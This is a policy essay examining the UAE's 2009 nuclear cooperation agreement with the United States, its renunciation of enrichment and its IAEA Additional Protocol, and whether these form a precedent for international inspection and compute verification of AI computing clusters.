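# The UAE's nuclear "gold standard" as a precedent for inspecting AI computing clusters

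## Nuclear safeguards, AI computing clusters and the question that links them

In a nuclear cooperation agreement signed with the United States in 2009, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel, the two steps in a civil nuclear programme that can yield material for weapons. It also agreed to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, wider access than ordinary safeguards do. These terms became the "gold standard" of American nuclear cooperation. The UAE is now building a computing campus with American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. Some researchers want governments to agree on limits for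 the most powerful AI systems, and such limits would need inspectors. Would a state that accepted intrusive nuclear inspection also accept inspection of its AI clusters?

The UAE's ambassador in Washington has compared safeguards for AI chips to those for the country's nuclear programme. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) promised audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments for American AI chips in the UAE. He said "This is nothing new" and pointed to the nuclear programme's strict safeguards. A year later, in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, Al Otaiba (2026) used the nuclear term, claiming "a gold standard for securing advanced technology". Both times he was talking about keeping chips secure from people who should not have them, but letting outsiders check what the chips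 compute would be a larger concession.

### The fuel cycle and its two routes to a weapon

Reactor fuel starts as uranium ore. A mill turns the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and a fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel. After some years in a reactor, the spent fuel goes to storage or a reprocessing plant.

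Natural uranium contains about seven atoms of uranium-235 in every thousand. Nearly all the others are uranium-238, which enrichment removes. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 860 of the 993 other atoms to reach 5 percent uranium-235, roughly the upper limit for ordinary reactor fuel. It has to remove about 965 to reach 20 percent, and about 992 to reach 90 percent, which the Arms Control Association (2026), a research and advocacy group in Washington, gives as weapons grade. A country that can make its own reactor fuel can therefore do most of the enrichment that a bomb requires, and the same machines, called centrifuges, can do the rest. Centrifuges also fit into small or underground sites, which makes a secret plant hard to find.

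Reprocessing can provide plutonium for a bomb. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. This plutonium cannot be used in a weapon while it remains in the highly radioactive spent fuel. A reprocessing plant separates it chemically, after which it can be used in new fuel or in a warhead.

A country can run reactors without enrichment or reprocessing plants by buying fuel on the international market and storing the spent fuel or shipping it away. A newcomer to nuclear power can therefore renounce both activities without losing any electricity. This also makes the inspectors' job simpler, because any centrifuge hall would break a promise not to enrich, whatever its purpose.

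### What safeguards check, and what Iraq hid from them

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five nuclear powers it acknowledges undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. A non-nuclear-weapon state may legally enrich uranium under IAEA safeguards, as the Arms Control Association noted in discussing Saudi Arabia. The UAE agreed in 2009 to forgo enrichment, although the treaty allowed it.

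Article III of the treaty, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, gives safeguards a single purpose, to verify that states are not diverting nuclear energy from peaceful uses to explosives. Each non-nuclear-weapon state concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors visit the sites where the material is held and compare the accounts with what they find.

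Iraq had an agreement of this kind. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams uncovered an extensive weapons programme that the IAEA's annual visits to declared facilities had almost entirely missed (US Congressional Research Service, 2017). Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, identified two gaps, neither of which better bookkeeping would have closed. Major parts of the programme were far from any declared site and had no visible connection with one. Other work took place at declared sites, in buildings that inspectors could not enter because their routine access was limited to agreed "strategic points".

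The teams that found all this had powers that no state normally accepts. They worked under Resolution 687, which set out the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms for a defeated Iraq. In an interview included in training material from PNNL, a US national laboratory, one participant called the arrangement "dream conditions for verification". The IAEA then had to work out how much of that access it could get from governments that had not lost a war.

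The IAEA began a reform programme at the end of 1993. According to its *Additional Protocol*, the agency already had the authority to make some improvements, such as environmental sampling and the use of satellite images, but it needed a new legal text to gain access to information and places across the whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste. Its board approved that text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Under the protocol, a state declares far more, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and inspectors may follow up at short notice in places where no nuclear material is supposed to be. Signing is voluntary, but a protocol is binding once in force, and a state that signs must accept the whole model text if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

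The UAE's consent was unusual because it combined an Additional Protocol with a renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing. Protocols alone are common. The Arms Control Association put the number of states that have ratified one at 144, and although the number was lower in 2009, the practice was already established. Consent may not last, however. Iran applied an Additional Protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers and stopped in 2021, three years after the United States had withdrawn from the deal.

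### What a 123 agreement requires

The renunciation has a different legal basis from the IAEA's instruments. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars significant nuclear trade with another country until the two governments have concluded a framework agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025) lists reactors, critical reactor parts and reactor fuel among the exports this covers. The president submits each agreement to Congress, which has 90 days of continuous session to review it. An ordinary agreement may then take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it.

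The act lists nine conditions. For example, a partner without nuclear weapons must have IAEA safeguards on its whole programme, not use what it receives for military purposes, and get American consent before enriching or reprocessing material obtained or produced under the agreement. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand its goods back.

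As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out in its *Fact Sheet* (2018), the consent requirement for enrichment covers only material and facilities that come from the cooperation itself. A partner could get centrifuges and uranium elsewhere and enrich without breaching its 123 agreement. US law does not require a partner to renounce enrichment or adopt an Additional Protocol, although American governments long pressed for the protocol. The UAE's terms went beyond the law on both counts.

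In the narrow sense, "gold standard" means renouncing enrichment and reprocessing, though members of Congress often include the Additional Protocol as well. Few governments have followed the UAE even in the narrow sense. The Arms Control Association, in *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*, named Taiwan's 2013 agreement as another with such provisions. The agreement that the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 contains neither the renunciation nor the protocol.

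### AI clusters and compute verification

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips linked closely enough to work on one problem together. Developers use clusters to train models, which can take months of continuous calculation, and to run finished models for users (inference). The same chips can often do both.

The industry measures clusters by the electricity they draw. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) distinguishes the planned UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi from its first phase, Stargate UAE. The master plan for the campus calls for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. At full load, Stargate alone would use almost three times as much electricity as all the data centres now in the country.

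Most of this does not exist yet. Al Otaiba announced in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived. In late October, The National reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due within the year, that it was unclear how far the work had got, and that everything beyond the first phase was "on paper". It also cited a Reuters report that the UAE was redrawing the 5-gigawatt plan as a network of smaller, protected sites after Iranian strikes on data centres in the country. Any inspectors might therefore find hardened buildings spread across several sites instead of the single campus originally planned.

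Governments might want to inspect clusters because the largest AI models need enormous amounts of calculation, or compute, which depends on physical equipment. The compute that goes into a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed in actual use, and the duration. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. Someone who knows how many chips a cluster holds can work out the most it could have trained in a given period. A count of declared chips does not show what the cluster actually did or whether other chips went undeclared.

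Compute verification means checking how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are doing, to establish whether a country or company is keeping to an agreed rule. One such rule would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Verification could also test a claim that a set of chips is doing only inference and no training, an example given in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post on amodo, a blog on the subject. The reasoning behind both is familiar from arms control. *AI needs trust*, an article in the magazine of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that competition keeps any one country or laboratory from slowing down alone, and that a joint slowdown fails if each party suspects the others of cheating and cheats in turn.

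The most ambitious proposals would restrict AI development outright. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of training and verify the cap partly by tracking AI chips. Such a scheme could hardly leave out the Gulf, because developers could move their training to large clusters in any country outside the cap.

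As of December 2026, no international agreement limits the size or use of AI clusters, and no inspectorate has a mandate to inspect them. In November, several governments and AI companies endorsed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", under which the companies accept some independent testing of their models. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (BetaKit) lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands among its backers. *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (Global News) adds Japan and describes the text as non-binding. The UAE appears on neither list, and the United States and China had not signed. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue in May 2027, but *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*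 (Biometric Update) reported that the power to enforce any rules remained unsettled.

The tools for verifying frontier AI are also unfinished. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. By contrast, the IAEA had decades of safeguards practice when the UAE signed in 2009.

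### Three claims in the word "precedent"

To call the UAE's nuclear bargain a precedent for AI inspection can mean three things, and they stand or fall separately.

It can mean simply that the UAE has consented to intrusive inspection before. Documents can largely settle this claim, because it concerns what a government signed and what inspectors then did. If true, it shows that the Emirati leadership does not consider foreign inspectors on its soil unacceptable in principle. How much more it shows depends on who had access and how far that access went in practice. The IAEA is an international agency that answers to its member states, whereas the overseers Al Otaiba has offered for AI chips are the American and Emirati governments, supported by private auditors and American companies.

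A stronger claim is that the UAE's reasons for consenting apply again. Governments accept inspectors in exchange for something. Al Otaiba's Fox News article, *US and UAE forge groundbreaking high-tech partnership based on AI*, credited the "strict safeguards" of 2009 with giving the UAE access to American nuclear know-how, in effect describing them as a condition of that access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests a similar exchange, in which countries might join an AI agreement in return for a share in safe AI applications, as IAEA members receive help with peaceful nuclear energy. But the UAE agreed to its nuclear terms before it had any reactors, whereas AI chips are already arriving. If the UAE can obtain them without letting anyone check what they compute, it lacks the motive it had in 2009, however well it has kept its nuclear promises.

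The last claim is that the methods inspectors use at nuclear sites would work at AI clusters. This has little to do with the UAE, because a country's willingness to admit inspectors doesn't determine whether their techniques work. Nuclear inspectors track a material they can weigh and sample, yet they missed Iraq's programme until the rules let them look beyond what the state had declared. Inspectors of AI clusters would face the same problem with undeclared chips. They would also have to establish what the declared chips had been computing, often in buildings that hold other companies' confidential information.

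## How the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing, 2008–2009

The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel four times between April 2008 and December 2009: in a policy paper, in a memorandum with the United States, in its 123 agreement and in its own nuclear law. Only the agreement and the law were binding. The UAE announced the policy before it signed anything with Washington, but the agreement included an explicit ban only after a new American administration reopened the text, which both governments had already signed. The promise's value for predicting how AI inspection might go depends partly on how much of it was Emirati policy and how much was an American demand.

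### The policy paper of April 2008

On 20 April 2008 the UAE published its policy on the "evaluation and potential development" of nuclear energy, usually called the white paper. Officials had spent six months on it and consulted the IAEA and eight governments, including those of the United States, France, Russia and South Korea, according to *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008), a report in the Middle Eastern business magazine MEED.

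The government wanted nuclear power because it expected the country would need more electricity than its gas supply could generate. *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (Blanchard and Kerr, 2009), a report for Congress, gives the official figures. The country had 16 gigawatts of generating capacity and expected to need 40 by 2020. Burning oil would reduce export income, coal was polluting and would have to be imported, and officials thought solar and wind could meet only 6 or 7 percent of peak demand by 2020.

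The white paper contained seven commitments, including full transparency and close cooperation with the IAEA. In one of them, the UAE renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing and chose instead to buy foreign fuel under long-term contracts. It also promised to conclude an Additional Protocol. The foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, said the renunciation was meant "to limit the danger of proliferation", Energy Daily reported. The UAE had not yet made a final decision to build a reactor.

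A day later, in Bahrain, Sheikh Abdullah and the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, signed a non-binding memorandum that repeated the renunciation. The State Department valued such memoranda partly as a chance to obtain specific commitments on safeguards and technology, Blanchard and Kerr wrote. It reached similar preliminary arrangements in 2008 with Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, which also agreed not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies, the Arms Control Association noted the following year. The Saudi pledge did not last, as the US–Saudi agreement of 2026 opens a path to enrichment of up to 20 percent, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Non-binding renunciations were thus not unusual in the Gulf in 2008, but the UAE, unlike its neighbours, let the United States make the pledge binding.

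### Two signatures and one new article

Negotiators finished a 123 agreement in early November 2008. The Bush administration did not send it to Congress that autumn, reportedly because the UAE asked it not to. Rice and Sheikh Abdullah signed the text on 15 January 2009, five days before Barack Obama took office. That left Obama to decide whether to submit it (Lake 2009, *U.S.-UAE nuclear deal to test Obama*, Washington Times).

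Obama's officials reopened the text with the UAE's consent. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Secretary of Energy Steven Chu told the president in a memorandum dated 20 April 2009 that the two governments had done this "principally to add a provision explicitly prohibiting" enrichment and reprocessing in the UAE. The provision became Article 7. In his message to Congress, Obama said it would turn an Emirati policy into a legal obligation to the United States. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) contains both the memorandum and the agreement.

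The January text may already have penalized enrichment. In December 2009 Blanchard and Kerr still quoted a passage that let the United States end cooperation if the UAE "possesses sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". The termination article signed in May contains no such passage, so the quotation probably comes from the earlier version. If so, the January terms would have allowed the UAE to enrich but let the United States end cooperation if it did, whereas under the May terms enrichment is itself a breach. The Arms Control Association traces the name "gold standard" to the January signing, before the agreement contained the explicit ban that the name now refers to.

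James Steinberg, the Deputy Secretary of State, signed the revised agreement in Washington on 21 May, and Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba signed for the UAE. Al Otaiba has since likened safeguards on AI chips to those on the nuclear programme.

### Congress, entry into force and the reactor contract

Obama sent the agreement to Congress the same day, and Representative Edward Markey at once introduced a resolution to block it. Members worried that companies in the UAE were passing sensitive goods to Iran, and their objections had little to do with fuel-making. A bill from Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen would have held up the agreement until the president certified that the UAE had improved its export controls and stopped such transfers. A video of a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family torturing an Afghan merchant added to the opposition.

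Support grew over the summer, and in July Ros-Lehtinen co-sponsored a resolution of approval. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Proposed U.S.-UAE Agreement on Civilian Nuclear Cooperation* (2010) records a hearing on 7 October at which the chairman, Senator Robert Casey, called the renunciation a binding standard that the United States should seek in all such agreements. The review period ended on 17 October without Congress enacting a law to block the agreement. The UAE's cabinet approved it on 26 October, and it entered into force on 17 December, when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes.

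Ten days later the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation, the state company in charge of the programme, awarded the main contract, for four reactors, to a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), even though the UAE had accepted the strictest American terms to date.

### What Article 7 forbids and what a breach would cost

Under Article 7, the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". The agreement defines these as plants designed or used mainly for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production or the manufacture of fuel containing plutonium. Heavy water matters because reactors that use it can run on unenriched uranium. Article 7 also bans other activities in the UAE "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, which would presumably cover a research laboratory as well as a plant.

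The ban applies wherever the equipment or uranium comes from, so it bars the UAE from enriching uranium at home with foreign help, which an ordinary 123 agreement would not prevent. It applies only within the country, so it would not stop the UAE from buying a share in an enrichment plant abroad.

If the UAE materially violates Article 7, the United States may stop cooperating, terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand the return of everything supplied under it, along with any plutonium or other special fissionable material produced with those supplies. The United States would have to pay fair market value for what it took back. It must also consider whether the violation was deliberate. If it was not, and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to allow a reasonable time to do so.

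The more of the programme is American, the more these rights would hurt. The Agreed Minute, an annex with the same force as the agreement, sets a proportional rule for fuel. If a quarter of the fuel in another supplier's reactor were American uranium, American consent rights would cover a quarter of the plutonium formed in that reactor.

The agreement runs for 30 years, to December 2039, but Article 7's ban on enrichment and reprocessing can outlast it. The ban continues for as long as any material, equipment or components under the agreement remain in the UAE or under its control, unless both governments agree that they are no longer usable for nuclear purposes. If the United States responded to a breach in the harshest way, by terminating the agreement and reclaiming everything it had supplied, it could therefore end the ban as well. The UAE would still have its obligations under the NPT.

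### Safeguards first, exports second

In 2009 the IAEA had almost nothing to inspect in the UAE. The country's comprehensive safeguards agreement, in force since 2003, came with a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks for states with little or no nuclear material. The Agreed Minute required the UAE to end this arrangement and bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports under the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement. No earlier American cooperation agreement had made exports depend on an Additional Protocol. The UAE signed its Additional Protocol on 8 April 2009, six weeks before the revised cooperation agreement, but had not brought it into force by the end of the year.

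The UAE had to meet the protocol condition before American exports could begin, which gave the United States leverage while the UAE was waiting for American goods. The renunciation in Article 7, however, is a direct prohibition rather than a condition for exports to begin.

The UAE also agreed that American government inspectors could enter its nuclear sites if the IAEA ever stopped applying safeguards. The two governments would then have to arrange an equivalent system, and the United States could take over much of the IAEA's work, including reviewing facility designs, requiring records and installing devices. Its inspectors would have access to "all places and data necessary" to account for the nuclear material. The UAE could have its own people accompany them and could refuse particular inspectors, but not unreasonably. Both governments preferred the IAEA and intended this arrangement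 only as a fallback.

At the UAE's request, the United States also gave advance consent for shipments of spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing. Spent fuel covered by a 123 agreement normally needs American permission to leave the country. The UAE must still notify Washington of each shipment and confirm that the material will stay under the European Atomic Energy Community's agreement with the United States. Any plutonium recovered from the fuel may return only if both governments agree. American officials conceded in their proliferation assessment that the renunciation limited the UAE's options for spent fuel, but they also saw an advantage in moving such fuel out of the Middle East.

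The United States also agreed to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply of fuel, which is weaker than a guarantee. In exceptional circumstances, it can require the UAE to send plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement to the United States or a third country, and it must pay fair market value for any material it receives.

### What the equal-terms clause grants

At the end of the Agreed Minute, the United States confirms that its terms for the UAE "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If another such state gets better terms, the UAE may ask for full details, which the United States must supply as far as its laws and its agreement with that state allow. The UAE may then ask for consultations "regarding the possibility of amending this Agreement" to restore equality.

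This clause gives the UAE a right to information and talks, but Article 7's ban on enrichment applies in full until an amendment takes effect. The clause sets no deadline and changes nothing automatically. The United States can refuse an amendment, because under Article 14 the agreement may "only be amended as agreed between the Parties". US law also requires a new proliferation assessment for any amended agreement.

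The UAE could argue that the opening words of the equal-terms clause are a promise in their own right, and that a better deal for a neighbour would break it. However, the agreement gives the UAE few ways to enforce that promise. Article 13 allows either side to end cooperation if the other violates Articles 5 to 10 or IAEA safeguards agreements, but it does not mention the equal-terms clause. The agreement leaves disputes to negotiation, consultation and other peaceful means that both sides accept, and provides no court or arbitrator that could impose an amendment.

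In 2009 many people in Washington expected the clause to work the other way, by making the UAE's conditions the minimum for later American agreements in the Middle East. Blanchard and Kerr read it this way too. Egypt's 1981 agreement contained a similar clause, which barred the United States from requiring stricter safeguards of Egypt than of any other state in the region. The United States therefore had to make the UAE's terms at least as strict as Egypt's. The UAE's clause likewise discourages the United States from offering other states laxer terms, because doing so would give the UAE grounds to reopen its own. But the clause cannot prevent such offers, as the Saudi agreement has since shown.

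### The ban in Emirati law

While Congress was reviewing the agreement, the UAE wrote the renunciation into domestic law. President Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan issued Federal Law by Decree No. 6 on 10 September 2009, and it took effect on 24 September, according to the UAE government's *Federal Decretal Law on Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2009). The state news agency announced it only on 4 October, three days before the Senate hearing. The U.S. Embassy in Abu Dhabi's leaked *cable 09ABUDHABI953* (2009) quotes Article 2, which forbids anyone to design, develop, build or operate an enrichment or reprocessing plant in the country.

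The law also created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation and a licensing system for nuclear material. The authority's board chose an American, William Travers, as its first director general. He had been the senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The domestic ban took effect almost three months before the 123 agreement and does not depend on it, so enrichment would remain illegal in the UAE if the agreement lapsed. The UAE government made the ban by decree and could presumably repeal it the same way, without US consent. Article 7 of the agreement would still forbid enrichment, since the UAE cannot change that article alone.

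### Why the UAE agreed

The UAE gave up a right it had no means of using. American officials found in 2009 that it had no fuel cycle and "virtually no indigenous science and technology base" in nuclear matters. It had no enrichment plant to dismantle and no workers whose jobs depended on one. It lost only the option to enrich later, though its request for help with spent fuel suggests that it regarded even this as a real loss.

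Access to American technology and expertise was a clearer gain. Abu Dhabi had already hired an American company, CH2M Hill, to manage the evaluation and design stage, and the state nuclear company hoped for joint ventures with American firms. Harold McFarlane of Idaho National Laboratory told the Senate hearing that consultants could work in the UAE without a 123 agreement but that large supply contracts depended on one. KEPCO's reactor descended from an American design and used American components, so the agreement mattered to the Korean project too. This helps to explain why the UAE wanted the agreement in force, but not why it renounced enrichment in 2008, because KEPCO did not win the contract until 20 months after the white paper appeared.

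The UAE also needed to repair its reputation. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, described the country as a vital transit point for Pakistan's purchases of nuclear-weapon parts for 25 years, until 2004. Dubai was a hub for the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In September 2008 American prosecutors charged eight companies, five of them based in the UAE, with crimes connected to exports to Iran. Emirati leaders had also seen the effect of opposition in Congress in 2006, when the state-owned company Dubai Ports World failed in a bid to run American port terminals.

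Renouncing enrichment did not directly address smuggling. The UAE responded to that concern separately. It passed an export control law in 2007, and in September 2008 Al Otaiba sent the US Commerce Secretary a list of six recent interdictions of Iran-bound ships. Two years after passing the law, the government had still not issued the regulations needed to apply it. A ban on enrichment was much easier to deliver than effective customs control in a busy port, and it gave Congress something definite to approve. The idea that the UAE offered the ban in place of effective customs control is an inference from the timing and from what Congress was asking for. No Emirati official is on record describing it that way.

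There is little evidence for the claim that imported fuel was cheaper. It's plausible, because a few reactors would hardly justify an enrichment plant, but Emirati officials did not publish the cost analyses they mentioned in briefings. In public they talked about security of supply. Hamad al Kaabi, the country's envoy to the IAEA, said in The National's *New law sets UAE's nuclear age in motion* that the UAE could rely on a "mature and diverse" international fuel market. The UAE had also pledged $10 million towards an international fuel bank, a reserve for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver.

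The contrast with Iran, which insisted on enriching its own uranium, was useful to both the UAE and the United States. Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that cooperation with the UAE would be a "distinct counterpoint" to countries that had chosen a different path, "in particular Iran". Senator Casey said that refusing to help the UAE could support Iran's false charge that the West wanted to keep Muslim nations from nuclear technology. Emirati statements were more guarded. In its white paper, the UAE said it hoped to set "a new model" for nuclear newcomers that would win international confidence, and most readers in the Gulf in 2008 would have understood that it was meant to replace Iran's.

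### Emirati policy or American demand

Both governments described the renunciation as voluntary, and Article 4 of the agreement refers to the UAE's "voluntary decision to forego any enrichment or reprocessing". A 2009 article published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-proliferation group, attributed the agreement's strength largely to policies the UAE had already adopted. The chronology supports this view. The white paper came out nine months before the agreement was first signed, and Emirati representatives said the commitment would hold with other suppliers too. The UAE signed nuclear cooperation agreements with two such suppliers, France in January 2008 and South Korea in June 2009. Blanchard and Kerr thought its programme was unlikely to suffer much if the United States refused to cooperate.

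Other evidence points to American influence. The United States was one of the governments consulted on the white paper, and it had been trying for several years to limit the number of countries that enrich. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia made much the same pledge to Washington in the same year, which suggests that the three countries did not arrive at it independently. The history of Article 7 is stronger evidence. In January the UAE had signed an agreement without the explicit ban, and it accepted the ban only after a new US administration reopened the text. The UAE's agreement with France, where no one seems to have insisted on a ban, mentions the renunciation only in the preamble.

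The two accounts are consistent if the policy and its legal form have different origins. The UAE chose to forgo enrichment after consulting the countries it hoped to buy from. The United States then insisted on making that choice enforceable, and as part of the same bargain it gave advance consent on spent fuel and promised equal terms. The UAE likewise promised an Additional Protocol in the white paper, and the United States later made it a condition of exports.

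If the renunciation was mainly Emirati policy, the UAE is likely to accept AI inspection when its leaders see an advantage in it, and outside pressure will matter less. If it was mainly a concession, the UAE's acceptance of AI inspection will depend on whether the supplier has something it needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The combined account sets a more demanding test, because the UAE had already announced the policy when the United States made it binding in 2009. The equivalent starting point for AI clusters would be an Emirati policy of letting outsiders check what the chips compute, but Al Otaiba's public offers have so far concerned only who can obtain the chips.

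## Inspections under the Additional Protocol and at Barakah, 2009–2026

In December 2010, the IAEA gained the legal right to wider access in the UAE. Full safeguards began to apply in 2017, three years before the first reactor started. For 2022, the agency concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

### From reduced duties to full safeguards

The UAE signed its comprehensive safeguards agreement on 15 December 2002, according to the preamble of a later nuclear treaty published by the UK government. The agreement came with a Small Quantities Protocol. The standard text of the time exempted a state from sending the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material and kept the IAEA from exercising its right to verify anything in the country. In 2005, the IAEA's board decided to replace that text with a stricter one. The IAEA considers its ability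 to draw a sound annual conclusion "significantly affected" where the old text still applies.

A Small Quantities Protocol stops operating once a state holds more than a small amount of nuclear material or brings any into a nuclear facility. The UAE's protocol stopped operating on 16 February 2017, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the United Arab Emirates and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), probably because fuel for the first reactor was arriving. The UAE and the IAEA formally cancelled it on 6 September 2021. The 2017 date is puzzling because the Agreed Minute of 2009 made ending the protocol a condition of American nuclear exports, and reactors with American components had been under construction since 2012. The IAEA's circular does not explain how the UAE and the United States handled this condition before 2017.

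The Additional Protocol took less time. The UAE accepted the IAEA's model text, asked for the board's approval in February 2009 and received it in March, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and IAEA sign Additional Protocol to Safeguards Agreement*. Hamad Al Kaabi, the UAE's envoy, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, signed it in Vienna on 8 April, World Nuclear News reported the next day in *Further nuclear commitments from UAE* (2009). It entered into force on 20 December 2010, Blanchard and Kerr wrote in a later edition of their report for Congress, and the IAEA circulated the text a month later.

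For just over six years, the UAE had the Additional Protocol in force while many of its basic safeguards were suspended. This mattered little in practice because Barakah was still under construction and had no fuel. But it means the UAE's record under full safeguards with an Additional Protocol began only in 2017.

### What the UAE has to declare

The UAE's protocol uses the same articles as the EU's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), a version of the model protocol that adds duties for the European Community. Under Article 1, the protocol prevails wherever it conflicts with the older safeguards agreement.

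Much of what a state must declare under Article 2 involves no nuclear material. The accounts that inspectors checked before 1997 would not have covered a laboratory that spun empty centrifuges. Under the protocol, a state must declare all fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls, even abroad. For private research, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work that takes place in the country and specifically concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain highly radioactive waste.

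The state also describes the scale of any manufacturing of listed sensitive products, such as centrifuge parts. It reports its exports of listed equipment every quarter and, if the IAEA asks, confirms imports that another country has reported. It must describe the use and contents of every building on a nuclear site and supply a map. It declares uranium mines, stocks of more than 10 tonnes of uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, and its approved fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. If the IAEA suspects that a workshop outside a nuclear site is connected with the work on the site, the state must make every reasonable effort to explain what happens there and who runs it.

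Article 3 requires a state to submit its first declarations within 180 days of entry into force, which for the UAE meant by mid-June 2011. The state must then submit an update by 15 May each year, even if nothing has changed. The UAE had almost no nuclear science or industry of its own, so it presumably had little to declare in most categories.

Inspectors can compare these declarations with satellite images, trade data and reports from other governments. The US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), which explains the protocol article by article, describes the declarations as a reference base that makes the early stages of a weapons programme much harder to conceal.

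### Where inspectors may go and how much notice they give

Under Article 4, the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything a state has declared, so it needs a reason for each visit. The agency's rights also depend on the location.

| Place | Ground for access | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | Selective checks that nothing is undeclared | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No alternative: the state must provide it |
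| Declared mines, uranium stocks, exempted material and certain waste | Selective checks that nothing is undeclared | Look around, count items, measure and sample material, examine records | No alternative: the state must provide it |
| Decommissioned facilities | Confirming that they are out of use | The same as on a nuclear site | No alternative: the state must provide it |
| Other declared places, such as research laboratories and equipment makers | A question about the declarations, or an inconsistency in them | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
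| Any other place the IAEA names | A question about the declarations, or an inconsistency in them | Take environmental samples, and do more only if these leave the question open | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent places or by other means |

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and planned activities. If inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other place on it at two hours' notice. In exceptional circumstances, such as when a shipment is about to leave, they can give less.

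An IAEA guide for national authorities (2014) describes one such visit, at a research reactor in an unnamed country. At the morning meeting on the second day of a design check, an inspector handed over a letter giving two hours' notice of a visit to the site's waste treatment and storage buildings, where the team meant to look around, take photographs and interview staff. Short notice can cause practical problems, as at a shutdown power plant in another country, where a 24-hour notice arrived towards the end of the working day, when all the staff had gone home.

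Environmental sampling is the most powerful tool on the list. An inspector wipes a surface, such as a vent grate or the top of a filing cabinet, with a cotton square, and a laboratory checks it for traces of nuclear material. Enrichment and reprocessing leave particles that are hard to remove completely, so a sample can contradict a declaration long after the equipment has gone. The inspectors announce no findings when they leave, because the analysis comes later.

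Article 7 allows a state to ask for managed access in order to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon, or to meet safety and security requirements. An operator might, for instance, agree a route that keeps inspectors away from proprietary equipment. The United States agreed with the IAEA on measures for its own protocol that include covering equipment, logging off computers and, in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas. At one location in the IAEA's guide, security staff escorted the inspectors and then reviewed their photographs with them. The inspectors must still be able to establish credibly that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

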